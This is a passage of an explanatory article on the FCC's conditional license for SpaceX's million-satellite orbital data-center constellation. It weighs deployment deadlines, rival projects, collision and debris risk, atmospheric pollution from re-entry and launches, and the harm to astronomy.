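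The order allows six bands of altitude and tilt. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reported that four are above 600 km and that SpaceX still has to give the FCC a debris plan for those altitudes. These four bands are probably the four groups in the March layout, because the layout and the license have the same upper limit of 1,002 km. If so, the disposal problem affects every satellite that SpaceX described in March. The problem should not delay the first AI1s if they fly no higher than 600 km.

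The FCC has treated Starlink similarly. In January 2026, it authorized 7,500 more second-generation Starlink satellites, for a total of 15,000, and put off a decision on the rest. According to SatNews, the 14,988 deferred satellites were meant for orbits above 600 km. The FCC had approved the first 7,500 in 2022, so SpaceX waited about three years for the second batch. Approval for Starmind's higher orbits could also be delayed.

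### A ceiling, not a forecast

The license allows SpaceX to operate up to one million satellites, but the order does not require it to build that many. SpaceX can meet the first deadline with a single satellite. If it misses a later deadline, the FCC would normally limit it to the satellites already in orbit, though the Amazon case shows that the agency may give a company more time.

The deadlines are also a poor guide to what SpaceX will do. Musk expects the first launches in 2027, six years before the license requires one. Reaching the full million by 2040 would mean launching 250,000 new satellites a year by the end of that period. At AI1's implied mass of 2.1 tons, that is about 14 full Starship loads a day, not counting replacements, while Starship has flown four times so far in 2026.

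On the other hand, a million satellites would be too few for Musk's largest plans. At 120 kilowatts each, a million AI1s would provide 120 gigawatts. If SpaceX met its goal of adding 100 gigawatts a year, it would reach the license's limit in about 14 months. If the satellites lasted five years, the constellation would eventually reach 500 gigawatts, or more than four million AI1s, so SpaceX would need either much more powerful satellites or another license.

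The FCC examined radio use, deployment and disposal, so its approval is also not evidence that orbital data centers will work. The license does not depend on whether the radiators can cool the chips, how long the chips last or whether a customer would pay for the results. The order removes a legal obstacle to the first launches, but SpaceX still has to solve the engineering and cost problems.

### Competing constellations

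SpaceX has many rivals in orbital computing, but by November 25 it had received the only US license for a data-center constellation. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, lists nine companies with such plans, according to Smith. Five of the nine are American and need FCC approval to communicate with the ground.

| Project | Proposed size | Status |
|---|---|---|
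| SpaceX's Starmind | Up to 1,000,000 satellites | Conditional license, none launched |
| Starcloud | Up to 88,000 | Constellation not approved by November 25, one test satellite launched in 2025 |
| Blue Origin's Project Sunrise | 51,600 | Not approved by November 25 |
| China's Three-Body Computing Constellation | 2,800 | First 12 launched in May 2025 |
| Google's Project Suncatcher | 81 in its example cluster | Two prototypes planned by early 2027 |

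Blue Origin applied for its own constellation in March, shortly after commenting on SpaceX's, so it has a direct commercial reason to want a statement that no company owns a shell. The number of satellites in its application, like the number in Starcloud's, is weak evidence of how many it will build, because applying for a license costs very little compared with launching a constellation.

The Chinese project, run by the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab, has put more computing satellites into orbit than its American rivals. Its satellites are much less powerful than AI1 and mainly process data collected in space. China's government licenses them, so the FCC's deadlines and disposal rules do not apply.

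Google planned its two prototypes with Planet, a satellite-imaging company, to test Google's chips and the laser links between satellites before building a larger cluster.

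## Collisions, re-entry and the night sky

About 15,000 active satellites were in orbit in 2026, according to Earthjustice's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals* (2026). SpaceX's license allows up to a million more. The new satellites would share their orbits with other operators' spacecraft, burn up in the atmosphere when they wore out, and reflect sunlight toward telescopes. The FCC treats the environment and astronomy as outside its jurisdiction, so much of the protection would depend on SpaceX's choices.

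### Collisions and dead satellites

*N* satellites in the same band of altitude form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs that could collide, so ten times as many satellites make about a hundred times as many pairs. Working satellites avoid collisions by holding their positions and moving aside when another object comes too close, which dead satellites cannot do.

SpaceX's claim that its system would fill only 0.005% of the available space does not account for the risk of collisions. The tubes it drew around the orbits would have the same volume whether each held one satellite or 11,000, even if half of them had failed. The tubes also cross each other. If the 30 rings in each 30-degree shell were evenly spaced, they would meet at 870 points. At 700 km, a satellite from each of the two rings that meet at a point would pass through it about every 18 seconds, and only timing would keep the satellites apart.

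A better measure is the volume of space a dead satellite sweeps through. In a May letter to the FCC, SpaceX put each satellite's area at 800 square meters and its mass at 3,000 kg, heavier than the 1.7–2.1 tons implied by AI1's published power ratio. Seen from a random direction, each satellite would cover about 400 square meters. If one of the 249,750 satellites planned for altitudes of 946–978 km failed, it would hit another if their centers passed within about 23 meters. At an average crossing speed of 3 km per second, it would sweep through about 150,000 cubic kilometers a year. The band would hold one satellite for every 43,000 cubic kilometers, so the dead one would hit another satellite three or four times a year if none moved out of its way.

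Working satellites would normally move to avoid a collision, but two dead ones cannot. The table shows the results of the same method for dead satellites, assuming they stay in the band and spread out evenly.

| Share of satellites that fail | Dead satellites in the band | Collisions between them per year | The same, counting only body and radiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 | 44 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 250 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
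| 0.01% | 25 | 0.004 | 0.0005 |

These are rough figures, but they show how much depends on reliability. A tenfold improvement cuts the number of collisions a hundredfold.

*Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026) puts the failure rate of Starlink satellites in orbit at about 1%. At that rate, each generation of a million satellites would leave 10,000 dead ones. SpaceX told the FCC in March that it had only one inactive satellite in orbit. Both figures can be right, because Starlink satellites fly low enough for the thin air to bring failed ones down.

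Atmospheric drag weakens quickly with altitude. SpaceX calculates that a dead data-center satellite would fall from 550 km in 1.2 years and from 585 km in 1.9 years. At 1,000 km the air is roughly 150 times thinner than at 500 km, and a simple drag calculation suggests that the same satellite would stay up for more than a century. Compact fragments, which meet less drag for their weight, could last much longer. Most of the planned satellites would fly above 600 km, and SpaceX has not yet provided its debris plan for those altitudes.

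For the lower orbits, SpaceX estimates that a dead satellite has a 1-in-3,800 to 1-in-1,400 chance of hitting a large object before it falls. If 1% of the 200,000 satellites planned there failed, that would mean about one collision per generation of satellites. But SpaceX left the solar arrays out of the collision estimate, though its drag figures appear to include them. The arrays make up most of the satellite's area, so including them could raise the risk up to eightfold. SpaceX says its tests showed that impacts on the arrays produce little debris. That is a reasonable argument that such collisions would be less severe, but it doesn't justify leaving the arrays out of an estimate of how often collisions would happen.

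Smaller debris is also dangerous. Low Earth orbit already contains more than a million pieces between 1 and 10 cm across, according to Marcy's *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). At 10 km per second, a 1 kg fragment carries about 50 million joules, the same as 12 kg of TNT. SpaceX is designing each satellite to have less than a 1-in-10,000 chance that small debris will prevent its disposal. Across a million satellites, that still allows up to 100 such failures per generation.

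SpaceX avoids collisions mainly by steering its satellites, which averaged about 40 avoidance maneuvers each in 2025. At the same rate, a million satellites would make more than one maneuver every second, and the rate per satellite would probably rise as traffic grew. Boley and colleagues cite the CRASH Clock, which estimates how soon a potential collision would occur if every operator lost the ability to steer. The estimate is already below three days.

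According to SpaceX's reply, NASA asked for the orbits and launch schedule and raised disposal and collision risk. It also warned that the lasers linking the satellites could interfere with sensitive instruments and with the cameras that spacecraft use to navigate by the stars. SpaceX promised to share deployment schedules and technical details and to work out avoidance strategies with NASA. It also plans to release new satellites at low altitude so that those with early faults fall quickly, though this cannot help with a satellite that fails after three years at 1,000 km. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) says SpaceX will have to report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and removed. Those reports should give outsiders some evidence of its failure rate.

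### Burning satellites and rocket exhaust

If a million satellites each last five years, 200,000 must come down every year, or about 550 a day. At 3,000 kg each, they would bring more than 1,600 tons of material into the atmosphere daily. Meteoroids bring in tens of tons a day by most estimates, and only a small part of that is aluminum.

A re-entering satellite melts and vaporizes, and its aluminum combines with oxygen to form tiny particles of aluminum oxide. These can drift down into the stratosphere, which contains the ozone layer. The particles can absorb or reflect radiation and provide surfaces for reactions that destroy ozone. The heat of re-entry also makes nitrogen oxides from the air, which can destroy ozone too.

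In 2023, a team led by Daniel Murphy of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported finding metal from spacecraft in about 10% of the sulfuric acid particles it had sampled by aircraft in the stratosphere. The measurement does not show how much harm the metal does. In 2025, Christopher Maloney and colleagues modeled the release of 10,000 tons of aluminum oxide a year and found that it could warm parts of the upper atmosphere by as much as 1.5°C. If a third of each Starmind satellite were aluminum and all of it turned to oxide, the full constellation would release nearly 40 times as much oxide a year as in that model. The warming would not necessarily be 40 times as great, because the particles may clump together and fall faster. Boley and colleagues say the amount of metal would be orders of magnitude greater than any yet modeled.

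Burning up satellites completely during re-entry protects people on the ground but leaves more metal in the atmosphere. SpaceX says no piece of a satellite would land with more than 15 joules of energy, so it counts the casualty risk as zero. It has also asked for the option of sending satellites from the higher orbits into orbit around the Sun, which would keep their metal out of the atmosphere. Leaving Earth orbit from an altitude of 1,000 km requires a velocity change of at least 3,000 meters per second, about 16 times the change needed to bring the satellite down.

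Launches also add exhaust to the atmosphere. Replacing 200,000 three-ton satellites a year would take 6,000 Starship flights with full 100-ton loads, or about 16 a day. Burning methane produces carbon dioxide, water vapor and a little soot. Soot matters more in the stratosphere than near the ground because no rain washes it out there, so it can absorb sunlight for years.

SpaceX calls orbital data centers "the most environmentally responsible choice" for meeting demand for AI. It may have a good case on carbon dioxide alone. A Starship launch burns roughly 1,100 tons of methane, which produces about 3,000 tons of carbon dioxide. A full load of 33 satellites would supply about 4 megawatts of computing, so the fuel would emit about 0.8 tons of carbon dioxide per kilowatt. Running a kilowatt of computing on the ground for five years takes about 50,000 kilowatt-hours, including cooling. Generating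 that electricity from gas, at 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, would emit about 20 tons, some 25 times as much.

The comparison leaves out emissions from building the satellites and from making and chilling the propellant. The advantage would also shrink or disappear if the ground data center ran on solar power and batteries. Avoiding carbon dioxide emissions on the ground does not cancel soot or metal released high in the atmosphere, since these pollutants do different kinds of damage.

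SpaceX acknowledges gaps in the science. It has offered to time some re-entries so researchers can observe them, and to deploy far fewer satellites at first while it compares actual effects with the models. This is a sensible way to learn, but the company has not named a level of pollution at which it would stop expanding.

### The magnitude 7 goal

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. Fainter objects have higher numbers, and a difference of five magnitudes means a hundredfold difference in brightness. SpaceX aims to keep its data-center satellites fainter than magnitude 7, the limit the International Astronomical Union recommends.

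The limit has two purposes, as Hainaut (2026), in *Large or bright satellite constellations*, explains. A satellite fainter than magnitude 7 is invisible to the naked eye. It is also too faint to overload the camera of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which is surveying the whole southern sky. Overloading adds false trails beside the real one and spoils much more of the image. Satellites above 550 km cross the camera more slowly, so they have to be fainter still:

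*V* > 7 + 2.5 log₁₀(*h* / 550)

where *V* is the magnitude and *h* is the altitude in kilometers. At 1,000 km the limit is about 7.65. The union also recommends flying below 600 km, which most Starmind satellites would not do.

Marcy estimated the brightness of much larger data centers by scaling up from existing satellites. A 5-gigawatt data center whose panels turn 25% of sunlight into electricity would need about 15 square kilometers of panels, equal to a square almost 4 km on each side. Starlink satellites with about 105 square meters of panels appear at magnitude 6 to 7.5. The data center would have about 140,000 times that area, and Marcy assumed it would reflect proportionally more light. That would make it about 13 magnitudes brighter, at −5.5 to −7, brighter than Venus. From 550 km away, it would look nearly as wide as the Moon. In a dawn–dusk orbit, it could be visible for about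 90 minutes after sunset and before sunrise.

The same method can be applied to the 70-meter AI1, although those results cannot. An 800-square-meter satellite has 7.6 times the area of the Starlink panels, which makes it 2.2 magnitudes brighter, or about magnitude 3.8 to 5.3 at 550 km. To reach magnitude 7, SpaceX would have to cut the reflected light to between a fifth and a nineteenth of that level.

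Keeping the satellites within the recommended brightness is difficult but not obviously impossible. SpaceX is testing shades and ways of tilting the satellite's surfaces. Turning a solar array 20 degrees away from the Sun reduces its power by only about 6%, and AI1's radiator, which is edge-on to the Sun, should catch little direct sunlight. But Boley and colleagues report that today's much smaller satellites still exceed the recommended brightness, and that SpaceX told the FCC in September that its satellites might have areas of up to 1,500 square meters. SpaceX will have good evidence of how bright the satellites are only after it measures a prototype from the ground.

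### Telescopes and the naked eye

*The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (Jangid, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of the Rubin survey with the 998,240 satellites in SpaceX's March layout. On average, about 20% of images contained a sunlit satellite, but on some nights more than 80% did. About 84% of the satellite streaks were brighter than magnitude 7. Images taken in twilight, when astronomers look for asteroids near the Sun, lost an average of 7% of their pixels, and the worst lost 96%.

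Jangid and colleagues assumed 400-kilowatt satellites with nearly three times AI1's array area, so their results are probably too pessimistic for that first design. With a tenth of the satellites, the average twilight loss fell only to 2.3%, because one very bright streak can ruin much of an image.

Hainaut tested how much the magnitude goal matters, using a million satellites about an hour and a half after sunset.

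| Magnitude at 550 km | Rubin image lost, looking straight up | Rubin image lost, looking low toward the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| 6 | 39% | All |
| 5 | All | All |

His estimated losses at magnitude 6 are much higher than Jangid and colleagues' estimates, largely because he counted the false trails that an overloaded camera produces. Even at magnitude 7, a more conventional camera taking five-minute exposures would lose 6–16% of its view. He recommends keeping the worldwide total below about 100,000 satellites, a tenth of what SpaceX's license allows.

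Estimates of the sky's background glow differ even more. Hainaut found that satellite light scattered by the atmosphere would add less than 1%, even with magnitude 5 satellites, while Jangid and colleagues expect the moonless sky near twilight to become more than ten times brighter. Jangid and colleagues modeled brighter satellites at an earlier hour, which explains part of the difference, but astronomers will need better models to resolve it.

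Naked-eye estimates also vary widely. Hainaut expects nearly 2,000 satellites to be visible an hour after sunset if they are of magnitude 5. Boley and colleagues count about 98,000 brighter than magnitude 5 on a winter evening at 30 degrees latitude, compared with about 500 stars. They treated each satellite as a plain reflecting sphere, which by their formula would shine at about magnitude −0.5 from 550 km away. That is at least four magnitudes brighter than the estimate scaled from Starlink, so their count is better read as a warning about undimmed satellites than as a forecast. The satellites in 30-degree orbits might also be visible by moonlight after they enter the Earth's shadow, according to *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (2026).

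Passing into the Earth's shadow does not reduce a satellite's interference with radio telescopes. The American Astronomical Society worried that stray signals from a million transmitters would add up. SpaceX answered that its radio links are only a backup, that it would filter the signals, and that it already has an agreement to keep Starlink's beams away from major US telescopes. These measures deal well with deliberate transmissions but do not cover the faint radio noise that would leak from the 120 kilowatts of electronics on each AI1. Infrared telescopes could also detect the heat from the radiators. SpaceX says no widely accepted limit exists for that, and it is working with the National Science Foundation to set one.

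After the FCC approved the constellation, the society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and argued that the satellites would undermine decades of federal investment in telescopes and the public's ability to enjoy the night sky, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. The simulations support the complaint about telescopes if SpaceX builds most of the constellation and misses its brightness goal. They give much less reason to object to the first few hundred satellites, which SpaceX could use to test whether it can meet that goal.
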